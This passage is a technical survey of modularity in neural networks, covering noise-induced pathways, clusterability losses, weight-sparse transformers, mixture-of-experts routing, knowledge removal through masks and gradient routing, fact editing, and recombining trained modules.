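where *h* is the neuron's activation and *σ* sets the strength of the noise. If *α* is 0, all neurons are equally noisy. If *α* is 1 or 2, more active neurons are noisier, as is often true in the brain. The networks mixed all four inputs when there was no noise or when *α* was 0. When *α* was 1 or 2, they developed four separate pathways.

For a network with one hidden layer, the average squared error that the noise adds to the output is

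*σ*² × sum over outgoing weights of (*w*² × |*h*|^*α*).

When *α* is 0, this is a penalty on the squared weights, a standard technique called weight decay. It doesn't favor separate pathways because mixing signals need not make the weights larger.

Suppose two neurons have to pass on signals *x*₁ and *x*₂, each distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. Each signal can have its own neuron, or one neuron can carry (*x*₁ + *x*₂)/√2 and the other (*x*₁ − *x*₂)/√2. The next layer can recover both signals either way, and the squared outgoing weights add up to 2 in both cases. In a linear network with *α* = 2, the average penalty is also the same for both arrangements, at 0.67*σ*².

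But a ReLU neuron can't output a negative number, so the neuron that carries the difference needs a bias to keep its sum above zero. The bias makes the neuron more active and raises the penalty for mixing to 1.17*σ*². A larger network could avoid this increase by using a separate neuron for the negative values, so the example is a simplified explanation of why the activation function matters. In the experiments, linear networks trained with *α* = 2 didn't develop separate pathways.

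Qian and colleagues then removed the noise and used the formula itself as a training penalty, summed over all layers. This also produced separate pathways. Penalizing activations alone did too, but it left some neurons permanently inactive. The formula penalty avoids this because it barely affects neurons whose outgoing weights are small, so those neurons can become active again.

The theory may also explain why dropout made networks more clusterable in experiments by Filan and colleagues and by Lange and colleagues. Dropout silences a neuron with probability *p*, which changes its activation by *h*, so the average squared disturbance is *p* × *h*². Dropout is therefore noise with *α* = 2, and Qian and colleagues confirmed that it produced modular connections in their networks.

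Training with the penalty can reveal a division that isn't visible in the inputs. In one task, the network had to combine two of the four inputs before computing the functions. The first layer of the trained network had three modules, one of which combined the two inputs, and the later layers had four. When the task instead required mixing two of the results, the network kept four separate pathways until the last layer, where it mixed only those two.

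However, discovering the division takes a lot of data. To learn that an output doesn't depend on an input, the network needs examples close enough together to show that changing the input has no effect. Qian and colleagues estimate that the number of examples grows roughly as

*D* × *m*^*D*,

where *D* is the number of inputs and *m* is the number of examples needed for one input. If *m* is 10, four inputs require about 40,000 examples and eight require about 800 million. A learner that knew the division in advance could manage with about ten. Their experiments also showed exponential growth.

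They report two benefits of modular networks. The first is robustness to noise added during testing. Under this noise, networks trained with the new penalty made smaller errors than those trained with weight decay, provided there was enough training data for modularity to develop. But they had derived the penalty from the same kind of noise, so the test would probably favor the penalty even if modularity contributed nothing.

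The second benefit is generalization beyond the range of the training data. The experiments used networks built with separate pathways, and functions that process two inputs separately before combining them. The design matched the task, so the experimenters had already supplied the knowledge of how to divide it, which is hard to discover. The result shows that the right modules help a network generalize, but not that a network that has to find its own modules would gain as much.

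### Clusters that don't specialize

Like Filan and colleagues' regularizer, the clusterability loss in Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, directly targets the weights. The researchers divide the neurons on each side of a weight matrix into *k* clusters and compute

*C* = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights).

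Training then raises *C* while keeping the error on the task low. A random division into *k* equal clusters gives a *C* of about 1/*k*. For the small language model Pythia-70m with four clusters, *C* was 0.24 before this training and 0.97 after two passes through the data. The researchers chose the clusters arbitrarily, since starting from better ones brought no lasting gain.

Two tests measured what each cluster does: one silenced every other cluster, and the other silenced only that cluster. In an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 with a clusterability loss, one cluster was both sufficient and necessary for recognizing trucks. This is weak evidence that the loss caused the specialization, because in the same tests, arbitrary clusters in a network trained without it also specialized in particular classes. In the language model Gemma, trained on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialized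 with or without the loss.

The results for GPT-2 are hard to interpret. According to the main text, most examples could be solved by only one or two of the modular model's clusters, but according to an appendix, the same chart shows that three of the four clusters could often solve an example alone. In another test, the modular GPT-2 failed on about 80% of examples when only one cluster was active, so the clusters were not self-sufficient.

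One likely reason for the lack of specialization is that the penalty separates clusters only within individual matrices. Earlier layers can still send any information to any cluster, and later layers can combine the results. Golechha and colleagues note that the clusters would have to line up across several matrices to form deeper modules. The pathways that Qian and colleagues produced lined up from input to output. If no route connects an input to an output, the output can't depend on that input, so in that extreme case structure guarantees a functional difference.

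The clusterability loss produced smaller circuits. Golechha and colleagues deleted connections that weren't needed to recognize each CIFAR-10 class and counted what remained. Circuits in the ordinary network had 61% more parameters on average than those in the clustered one. They count 1,024 penalized connections, which are the ones between clusters, among the network's 271,424 parameters. A layer that connects 64 neurons to 64 others has 3,072 connections between its four clusters, but that is still only about 1% of the network, so deleting them can't explain the smaller circuits.

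The clustering may not change how a network solves its task. A one-layer transformer with every component completely clustered learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. Its internal representation of the numbers closely resembled that of an ordinary network, which suggests that both use the same algorithm.

### Short connections in networks that choose actions

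Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network according to the rewards its actions produce, to train small networks to move through grid worlds. The networks had to either reach a goal in two or three dimensions while avoiding moving obstacles, or go to one of two keys. Their inputs were the positions of objects relative to the agent, and their outputs were the possible moves.

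They gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalized long connections, using

penalty = *λ* × sum over weights of log((*d* − *d*ₛ) × |*w*| + 1),

where *d* is the distance between the two neurons, *λ* sets the strength of the penalty, and *d*ₛ adjusts how much distance matters. The logarithm makes one large weight cheaper than two small ones. If *d* − *d*ₛ is 1, for example, a weight of 2 costs 1.10 and two weights of 1 cost 1.39. During training, neurons also swapped places within their layer when this reduced the penalty.

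The networks developed separate pathways for different axes of movement. In the obstacle worlds, the pathways became completely independent under a strong penalty. In the key world, they still shared the input that identified the correct key, which every movement decision required.

A standard method for finding groups in networks, the Louvain algorithm, often cut these pathways into pieces between layers. Soligo and colleagues therefore merged neighboring groups whenever this increased

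isolation + agreement.

Isolation is the share of a group's connection strength that stays inside the group, averaged over groups. Agreement measures how well the groups match a second set of groups based on correlated activations. Merging raised isolation by 16.8% and agreement by 33.7% on average.

The modules' functions were tested by replacing every parameter in one module with −50. In one case in the three-dimensional world, this reduced movement along one axis by 83%. In a strongly penalized network for the key world, it reduced up-and-down movement by 95%. In a less penalized network for the same world, disabling one module reduced up-and-down movement by 91%, but disabling the other reduced left-and-right movement by only 42%.

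These reductions are weaker evidence than they seem, because the modules extend to the outputs for particular moves, and extreme negative parameters may just prevent the network from choosing those moves. The behavior of the rest of the network is stronger evidence. In the obstacle worlds, the agent succeeded less often, but the share of its actions that led to failure didn't increase. The remaining modules apparently still produced good decisions about their own axes.

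Soligo and colleagues also reversed the sign of every parameter in a module. In the three-dimensional network, this reduced success by 73% on average, compared with 36% for the −50 replacement. Reversing a module makes the agent move the wrong way, whereas disabling it mostly stops the agent from moving along the module's axis.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

A more general approach forces most of a network's weights to zero without specifying how the rest should be arranged. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes language models that OpenAI trained this way. The circuits for a set of simple tasks were on average about 16 times smaller than those in dense models (models without this restriction) that predicted text similarly well. Removing a circuit's few nodes from the intact model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary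 as well as sufficient.

The exact ratio depends on how accurate a circuit has to be, because higher accuracy requires more connections. The results are also weak evidence of separation between tasks, since two tiny circuits could still share most of their nodes.

Even single weights sometimes seem to have describable roles. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. It also counts the zero weights as trivially interpretable, which makes sense for someone who wants to understand the whole network but raises the total without explaining any computation.

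The comparison at equal prediction error doesn't show how much sparsity limits a model of a given size. A dense model can compute anything that a sparse model of the same shape can, because it can set the same weights to zero. Forcing those zeros can only narrow the choice of solutions, so a sparse model may need to be larger to perform equally well. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes these models as keeping only "some language modeling capability".

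### What experts specialize in

Mixture-of-experts models, such as the OLMoE model used in the aphasia experiments, are divided by design into parts called experts, which replace a layer's feed-forward block. A router scores every expert by multiplying the incoming activations by a weight matrix. It converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, keeps the *k* highest, and adds up those experts' outputs, each multiplied by its number.

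For example, if four experts receive scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, the converted scores are 0.64, 0.24, 0.09 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the layer outputs 0.64 times the first expert's result plus 0.24 times the second's. The other two experts are not used for this word. Designers also add a training penalty for uneven use of the experts, since the router might otherwise use only a few.

An expert contributes exactly zero at positions where it isn't used, so routing is more informative than a neuron's activation. But routing shows only when an expert is used, not what it computes or whether another expert could have replaced it.

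Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, use the term "superposed specialization" for the possibility that each expert handles many narrow, largely unrelated kinds of input, much as a neuron in superposition responds to unrelated features. They contrast this with the natural expectation that one expert would handle medicine and another mathematics.

They give two reasons to expect this. Two unrelated subjects seldom occur together, so one expert can handle both with little interference. The penalty that spreads work across experts may also send related text to different ones. If a training batch contains mostly medical text, for instance, the router has to divide it among many experts.

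Lasy and colleagues tested the idea on OLMoE and on gpt-oss-20b, which uses 4 of 32 experts per layer. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network, to represent the activations as a few active features from a large collection. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predicted when it would be selected, had a language model describe them, and sorted all the descriptions into about 50 groups by meaning.

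An expert's 20 features fell into 10.8 groups on average in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b. They would fall into one group if each expert had a single subject, and into about 16.6 if they were sorted at random. Experts are therefore more coherent than random collections of features but far from having one narrow subject.

The test probably exaggerates the mixture somewhat. A broad subject such as medicine could cover several of the 50 groups, since anatomy and drugs might fall into different ones. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert, even though the model uses several experts at once. If four experts share the work on medical text, this rule divides the medical features among them and makes each expert look less coherent. Still, some combinations are hard to describe as one subject. For example, one expert responded both to instructions in the C programming language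 and to herbs and spices.

The RouterInterp method combines an expert's top 45 features into one written description. A second language model uses it to predict whether the router selected that expert in new passages. The predictions were scored by F1, which combines the share of predicted selections that were correct with the share of actual selections that were predicted. The average was 0.49 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 for OLMoE. Descriptions based on the most frequent words scored 0.30 and 0.34, and always predicting that the expert was selected would score 0.26. The RouterInterp descriptions therefore partly capture when an expert is used, but they are long lists and miss many cases.

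Other recent findings are compatible with mixed experts, although they appear to favor experts with clear functions. As Lasy and colleagues recount, Bandarkar and colleagues (2026) found experts associated with particular languages, and Lasby and colleagues (2026) removed half of a model's experts while keeping most of its ability to write code. An expert can be important for Spanish and also do many other things, and the experts that are not needed for writing code may each have several functions in other tasks.

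Nobody has established whether the router groups inputs by subject or by the computation they require. Two unrelated subjects might require the same operation, and an expert that handles both would then have a single function that descriptions of its inputs would miss. A test would have to compare what the expert does to its different inputs, for example by checking whether its effect on programming text can replace its effect on text about herbs.

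### The price of separation

Separating a network into modules often makes it less accurate. In Béna and Goodman's experiments, accuracy increased with the number of connections between modules. Stronger noise made Qian and colleagues' networks more modular but also increased their error. Golechha and colleagues conclude that clustering didn't reduce overall performance, but their clustered Gemma model did worse than the ordinary one.

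By the time modules appeared in the grid-world networks, success had fallen by 11.4% and 12.5% in the two obstacle worlds but by only 0.8% in the key world. Avoiding obstacles may require more coordination between axes. But the modular networks also had 89 to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty, so their small size could explain the loss. A fair test would compare them with equally small networks that have no modules.

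Mixture-of-experts models involve a similar trade-off. Lasy and colleagues cite evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret when a model has a very large number of experts, but this requires more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computation, and more than successful open models typically use.

Findings from built modules may not apply to ordinary networks, partly because experimenters often choose tasks that divide neatly. A task made up of four unrelated functions has an obvious best division, and so does one made up of movements along separate axes. The best way to divide text prediction is much less clear. If researchers find no modules in a language model, it could be because training missed a useful division or because no such division exists.

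Training pressure toward modularity can also change the solution a network learns. A small circuit in a sparse model shows one way to perform a task, but a dense model may perform it differently. The modular-addition result suggests that the algorithm can stay the same under such pressure, at least in a tiny network. OpenAI's researchers compare the two kinds of model more directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Linear maps called bridges translate between the two models' activations, and training requires mixtures of sparse and dense layers to predict text well. If a change to a sparse circuit, translated through a bridge, had the predicted effect on the dense model, that would be evidence that the two models share a mechanism.

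Researchers can test methods for finding modules on networks with built-in modules, as they can on networks compiled from programs. They could start with four fully separate pathways and gradually add connections between them to see when masks, clustering or lesions no longer identify the pathways.

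## Using modules to edit, remove and recombine functions

If a network had modules, people could study it one part at a time, delete an unwanted ability, correct a fact or move a skill to another network. These uses require parts with different properties, so a part that works for one use may be useless for another.

### Fewer interactions to study

A network of 100 parts has 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs that might interact. If the parts form ten groups of ten, and each group affects the others only as a whole, there are 10 × 45 = 450 pairs within groups and 45 pairs of groups, or 495 in total. Understanding the network would then take about a tenth of the work.

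Grouping saves work only if the 4,500 pairs that cross group boundaries can safely be ignored individually. Even if each of these interactions is weak, they can add up. Suppose every pair inside a group interacts with strength 1 and every pair across groups with strength 0.1. There are ten times as many pairs across groups as inside them, so half of the total interaction is between groups. The researcher can still ignore the individual pairs if a single number summarizes one group's effect on another, as one thermometer reading summarizes the temperature of each of Simon's rooms. Otherwise, the researcher has to study the pairs individually. The clusters that Filan and colleagues found in their MNIST networks probably save little work, because their neurons connect mostly to neurons outside the cluster.

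The groups also have to stay the same across inputs. If a part works with one group on prose and another on code, a map based on prose will be wrong for code. A good test would be to use only the groups and their summaries to predict the effects of new ablations on new kinds of input.

### Deleting knowledge from a finished model

Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models*, looked for weights whose removal would make GPT-2 forget a small set of related facts, such as that a cafe is a restaurant. They used the same mask formulas as Csordás and colleagues but trained each mask on the model's behavior without the selected weights. The training aimed to make the remaining model's predictions about the target facts as uncertain as possible, preserve its predictions on other facts and ordinary text, and remove as few weights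 as possible.

They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between. The table gives averages for GPT-2 small over seven sets of 11 to 19 facts. The percentages refer to the weights in the upper half of the model's layers, the only weights the masks could remove.

| What they removed | Target facts | Other facts | Ordinary text |
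|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original perplexity) | 162.4 | 73.2 | 37.7 |
| Learned weight mask (1.4%) | +590.9 | −0.2 | +0.5 |
| Random weights (1.4%) | +24.3 | +14.6 | +2.2 |
| Learned neuron mask (4.7%) | +715.9 | +22.2 | +4.1 |
| Random neurons (4.7%) | +23.8 | +8.3 | +8.3 |

The weight masks were very selective, and the damage carried over to 20 other phrasings of the facts. The neuron masks harmed other facts more than random removal did, perhaps because each neuron helps store many facts.

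However, the masks did not identify a unique location for the facts. Masks trained on the same facts with different random seeds had an average overlap (IoU) of only 3–4%, compared with about 0.7% for random masks of the same size. For three of the sets, removing one mask raised the perplexity of the target facts by 379 on average, and removing three masks together raised it by 1,984. Removing only the weights shared by all three raised it by 8. There are therefore many ways to disrupt the same knowledge, and a mask that does so may leave much of it in the model.

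Further training also restored some of what the model had lost. Bayazit and colleagues removed the weights in a mask for the facts behind 363 questions in a multiple-choice test of common sense, then trained the model on the test's separate training questions. When they trained only the final layer, the model scored 22.8% on the 363 questions, compared with 37.2% for a model that had kept the weights. Guessing would score 20%. When they trained all the weights, the gap narrowed, with scores of 39.2% and 42.8%. Removing the weights then lowered accuracy on the whole test by more, from 42.3% to 37.2%, so the damage was no longer specific to the target facts. An adversary could train directly on the deleted facts, which would be a harder test of the removal.

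### Deciding in advance where knowledge goes

The difficulty of finding knowledge after training is a reason to choose its location beforehand. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, do this by controlling which parts of a network learn from which examples. Ordinary training works backward from the error to find how much each part contributed to it. Gradient routing multiplies each step of this calculation by a number *α* that depends on the example:

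routed slope at *v* = sum over the next nodes *u* of *α* × (routed slope at *u*) × (effect of *v* on *u*).

If *α* is 1 everywhere, this is ordinary training. If *α* is 0 for a connection, the network learns nothing from the example through that connection, but it still uses all its parts to make predictions.

To remove knowledge of viruses from a model with 0.7 billion parameters, Cloud and colleagues chose 20 words and word fragments, such as "virus" and "vaccine", and routed what the model learned from them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the prediction error by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on general web text. They then trained the model on general text for 32 steps to repair it, and on two biology papers for 20 steps to see whether the knowledge came back. Afterwards, the error was 0.18 above its original level on biology and 0.03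 above it on general text. The removal was therefore selective only after repair, and by then most of the initial increase in error on biology had disappeared.

The error on the rest of the biology text rose by almost as much, so the result did not depend only on the 20 chosen words. Cloud and colleagues explain this by "absorption". Once the chosen neurons contain useful features for a subject, the model also uses them on related text that nobody has labeled. This reduces the error on that text, so other neurons are less likely to learn the same features.

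*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) made the separation stricter. Blocking the gradient calculation at a neuron's activation changes what earlier layers learn and still lets some weights outside the chosen region change. The paper's method, selective gradient masking, completes the calculation and then cancels the updates to all weights outside the region. On text known to be unrelated to the target, it also switches the region off, so the rest of the model learns to work without it.

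In one study, researchers trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and confined knowledge of biology to one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons in each layer. After they deleted this region, the model was worse at biology than models trained without the biology articles. On other subjects, it performed like an ordinary model trained with about 5% less computation. It also lost some ability in medicine, chemistry and the environment, though less than a model trained without articles on those subjects.

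Shilov and colleagues tested whether knowledge of biology would return by retraining all the weights on a mixture of biology and other text. The masked model needed 350 steps to reach an ordinary model's error on biology, the same number as a model trained without biology or the neighboring subjects. A model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard unlearning method needed only 50. Relearning may have been slow partly because the masked model was slightly worse in general. In a comparison that allowed for this, the later part of its retraining resembled that of a model whose training data had excluded only the biology articles.

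Shilov and colleagues also found direct evidence of absorption in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the target. Unlabeled Spanish text produced its strongest updates in the Spanish region, even though nothing restricted its updates to that region. When they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabeled, about 144 million words and word fragments, the model without its Spanish region was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million.

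*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to several removable modules. Each layer has a large core that is always active and a small module for each special subject. The modules' outputs are added to the core's, so switching a module off removes its contribution.

The performance score is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same prediction error. In an experiment with children's stories, the model scored 0.95 on topics whose modules were on and 0.61 on one topic whose module was off. A model that had never seen that topic scored 0.65, so the 0.61 is consistent with removal. Both scores are this high because most of what a model needs to predict such a story is ordinary English, which it learns from the other topics.

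In a model with 800 million parameters and modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, removing modules again gave results close to those of separate models that had never seen the removed subjects. Retraining on 512 passages from a removed subject restored little, but the same retraining mostly reversed a standard unlearning method. When only half of the training data had labels, the score on removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for models trained without the labeled passages. The pattern held up to 5 billion parameters, although the two largest sizes had only one run each. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) applies routing to small modules added to frozen models with up to 32 billion parameters.

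These experiments are the best evidence that modules can make removal more reliable. But the modules exist because researchers assigned each one a subject, so the results don't show that ordinary training produces anything similar. Nor is a module sufficient for its subject, since a virology module can do nothing without the core. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that if a dangerous skill uses mostly the same knowledge as a harmless one, there may be no way to separate them.

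### Where a fact is and where to change it

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether finding where a model stores a fact helps in changing that fact, using 652 facts stored in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters.

They located each fact by causal tracing. For example, GPT-J completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with probability 0.923. Adding noise to the words "Space Needle" reduces this to 0.001. The researcher then restores the original activations in a few neighboring layers and measures

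tracing effect = (restored probability − noisy probability) / (original probability − noisy probability).

If restoring some layers brings the probability back to 0.5, their tracing effect is 0.54, and they must carry much of the information.

Hase and colleagues then used an editing method called ROME, which changes one weight matrix in one layer, to make the model give a false answer. The tracing effect explained only 1.6% of the variation in the edits' success, although edits should have worked best in layers with large tracing effects if storage determined the best place to edit. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation, and the layer and tracing effect together explained 94.8%.

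These percentages exaggerate the contrast. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably comes from its failure in the last layer, which leaves little for tracing to explain. However, Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and other goals, including erasing or strengthening a fact. Across these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

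The explanation may be that each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total. Suppose layer 5 adds 4 points to the score for "Seattle" and no layer adds anything for "Paris". An edit to layer 12 that adds 8 points for "Paris" changes the answer without changing layer 5. Tracing is still correct to identify layer 5 as the source of "Seattle". A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the edited layer stored the fact, and a layer where edits work poorly may still store it.

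Later results suggest that the relationship between tracing effects and editing success depends on the model and even on the prompt's wording. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares two models that generate text by filling in missing words. The rank correlation between the two measures across layers was 0.98 in one model but only 0.33 in the other, where edits worked in many layers with small tracing effects. In an example from *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), tracing placed a model's knowledge of where the Eiffel Tower is in layer 12, 16 or 20, depending on how the prompt was phrased.

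Where an edit is made may matter more for erasing a fact than for overriding it. If an edit only blocks the answer, the fact remains in the weights and could return. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this by planting invented people's personal details in known weights of models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and, when training on each group's details, changed only that group's randomly chosen 5% of the available weights. They then used three unlearning methods to try to remove the details of three groups and keep the rest.

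A method's precision score is the probability that it changes a randomly chosen target weight more than a randomly chosen non-target weight, or more clearly reverses what the target weight learned. Random changes would score 0.5. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best method scored only 0.515, although it almost completely stopped the model from giving the addresses. A simple method that was told which weights to change scored 0.915, as expected, and also preserved more of the other details.

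They then trained the models to answer questions about other people's details and checked whether the deleted email addresses came back. The model edited at the known location recovered the fewest addresses. This is some evidence that precise removal is more durable, but the advantage disappeared for numerical details, where the best ordinary method prevented recovery equally well. The methods also differed in ways other than location. A better control would apply the simple method to a random set of weights of the same size.

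According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, one study found that changing randomly chosen regions worked as well as changing the regions thought to store the knowledge. Changing any of many regions can stop a model from giving an answer, but it is harder to keep the answer from returning after retraining. When a model has spread a fact across most of its weights, there may be no small region to target, which is another reason to confine sensitive knowledge during training.

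Finding a mechanism may be more useful for editing than finding a layer. The emoticon edit, for example, changed what one component wrote without changing what it read. *Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) likewise treats evidence about location as only one factor in deciding where to intervene.

### Putting parts together

Recombination is a stricter test than removal, because a part has to work alongside parts it wasn't trained with. In *Composable Sparse Subnetworks via Maximum-Entropy Principle*, Caso, Fonio and colleagues (2026) train small networks to recognize a few classes each and to give uncertain predictions for all others. They then prune the weights each network doesn't need.

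The uncertainty matters when the networks' scores are averaged. Suppose one network classifies cats and dogs, and another classifies cars and trucks. Given a picture of a dog, the first network scores "dog" 4, "cat" 1 and the vehicles 0. If the second network scores everything 0, "dog" has the highest average, at 2. But if the second network wrongly scores "truck" 5, "truck" has the highest average, at 2.5.

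Adding the networks' weights is riskier than averaging their scores. For example, suppose networks A and B each multiply their input *x* by one weight and then by another. If both weights are 1 in A and 2 in B, the outputs are *x* and 4*x*, which add up to 5*x*. A network with the summed weights multiplies by 3 twice and outputs 9*x*. The extra 4*x* comes from paths that pass through one weight from A and one from B. These paths would not exist if A and B used different hidden neurons, so structural separation would make adding the weights safe.

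Caso and colleagues report that the combined network often matches one trained on all the classes, for image, text and tabular data. For simpler models and datasets, they also confirmed that the subnetworks' weights are connected by a path along which performance stays good. They take this as a justification for adding the weights. As with gradient routing, however, the training procedure creates these subnetworks.

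*What if a neural network were built from parts you could reuse* (2026) describes a software engineering group's work on the same problem since 2020. The group first split trained classifiers into one module per class, then extended the approach to convolutional networks in 2022 and recurrent networks in 2023. The paper reports that people can reuse and exchange the modules without retraining and still match the original accuracy, and that they can add a language to a translation model by adding a module. Matching accuracy doesn't show that the modules are separate, because each could contain its own copy of the feature detectors that every class needs.

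Combining modules in language models has had mixed results. In the string-editing experiments, the echo circuit almost stopped working when researchers combined it with the reverse circuit. Roland and colleagues had more success with the modules they trained. Their model performed well on virology with only the virology module on, and equally well with all four modules on, although it had never trained in that configuration. Since each module can be on or off, four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 versions of one model.

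Roland and colleagues compared these modules with LoRA adapters, small sets of weight changes trained separately for each subject on top of the same frozen model. One adapter worked about as well as one module, but adding all four adapters made performance worse on every subject. They don't know why their modules combine better. One possible explanation is that the core learned to work with irrelevant modules switched on, because they sometimes switched on a random module while the core trained on general text.

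The adapters' failure illustrates a general problem with merging fine-tuned models. If one task raises a weight by 0.3 and another lowers it by 0.3, adding the changes cancels both. Masks could reduce such conflicts by keeping only the changes each task needs, especially if the tasks need changes to different weights. But masks can't prevent all interference, because both sets of changes still affect the activations that later layers receive.

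### Learning a new task without losing the old one

The same conflict occurs when a network learns tasks one after another. Suppose tasks A and B share a weight *w*, and their errors are (*w* − 1)² and (*w* − 3)². Training on A and then B moves the weight from 1 to 3 and raises A's error from 0 to 4. Training on both together moves the weight to 2, which leaves an error of 1 on each task. Giving each task its own weight reduces both errors to 0.

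Freezing a task's weights prevents later training from changing them, which is how the network in the permuted MNIST experiment kept its ability to perform earlier tasks. But frozen weights leave less room for new tasks. If each task needs 10% of the weights and shares none, the network is full after ten tasks. If every task after the first can reuse earlier tasks' weights for half of what it needs, the network can hold 19. Using the right weights also requires identifying which task is being performed.

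Separate weights also prevent training on one task from improving performance on another. Roland and colleagues tested an earlier design, DEMix, which gives each subject its own module in every layer but has no shared core. It performed poorly when some subjects had little data, because each module had to learn the basics of language separately. A shared core avoids this duplication, but training on later tasks may again interfere with earlier ones if it can change the core.

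One compromise is to train a core on general text, freeze it and add an adapter for each new subject. Freezing the core prevents it from losing what it has learned, and in Roland and colleagues' experiments a core with a single adapter performed nearly as well as a model trained on both general text and the adapter's subject from the start. But a frozen core can't improve from training on new subjects, and an adapter may be too small for a subject with a lot of data. Their own method lets training on special subjects update the core some of the time. More frequent updates make the model better at those subjects but leave more knowledge of them in the core, where switching off a module can't remove it.
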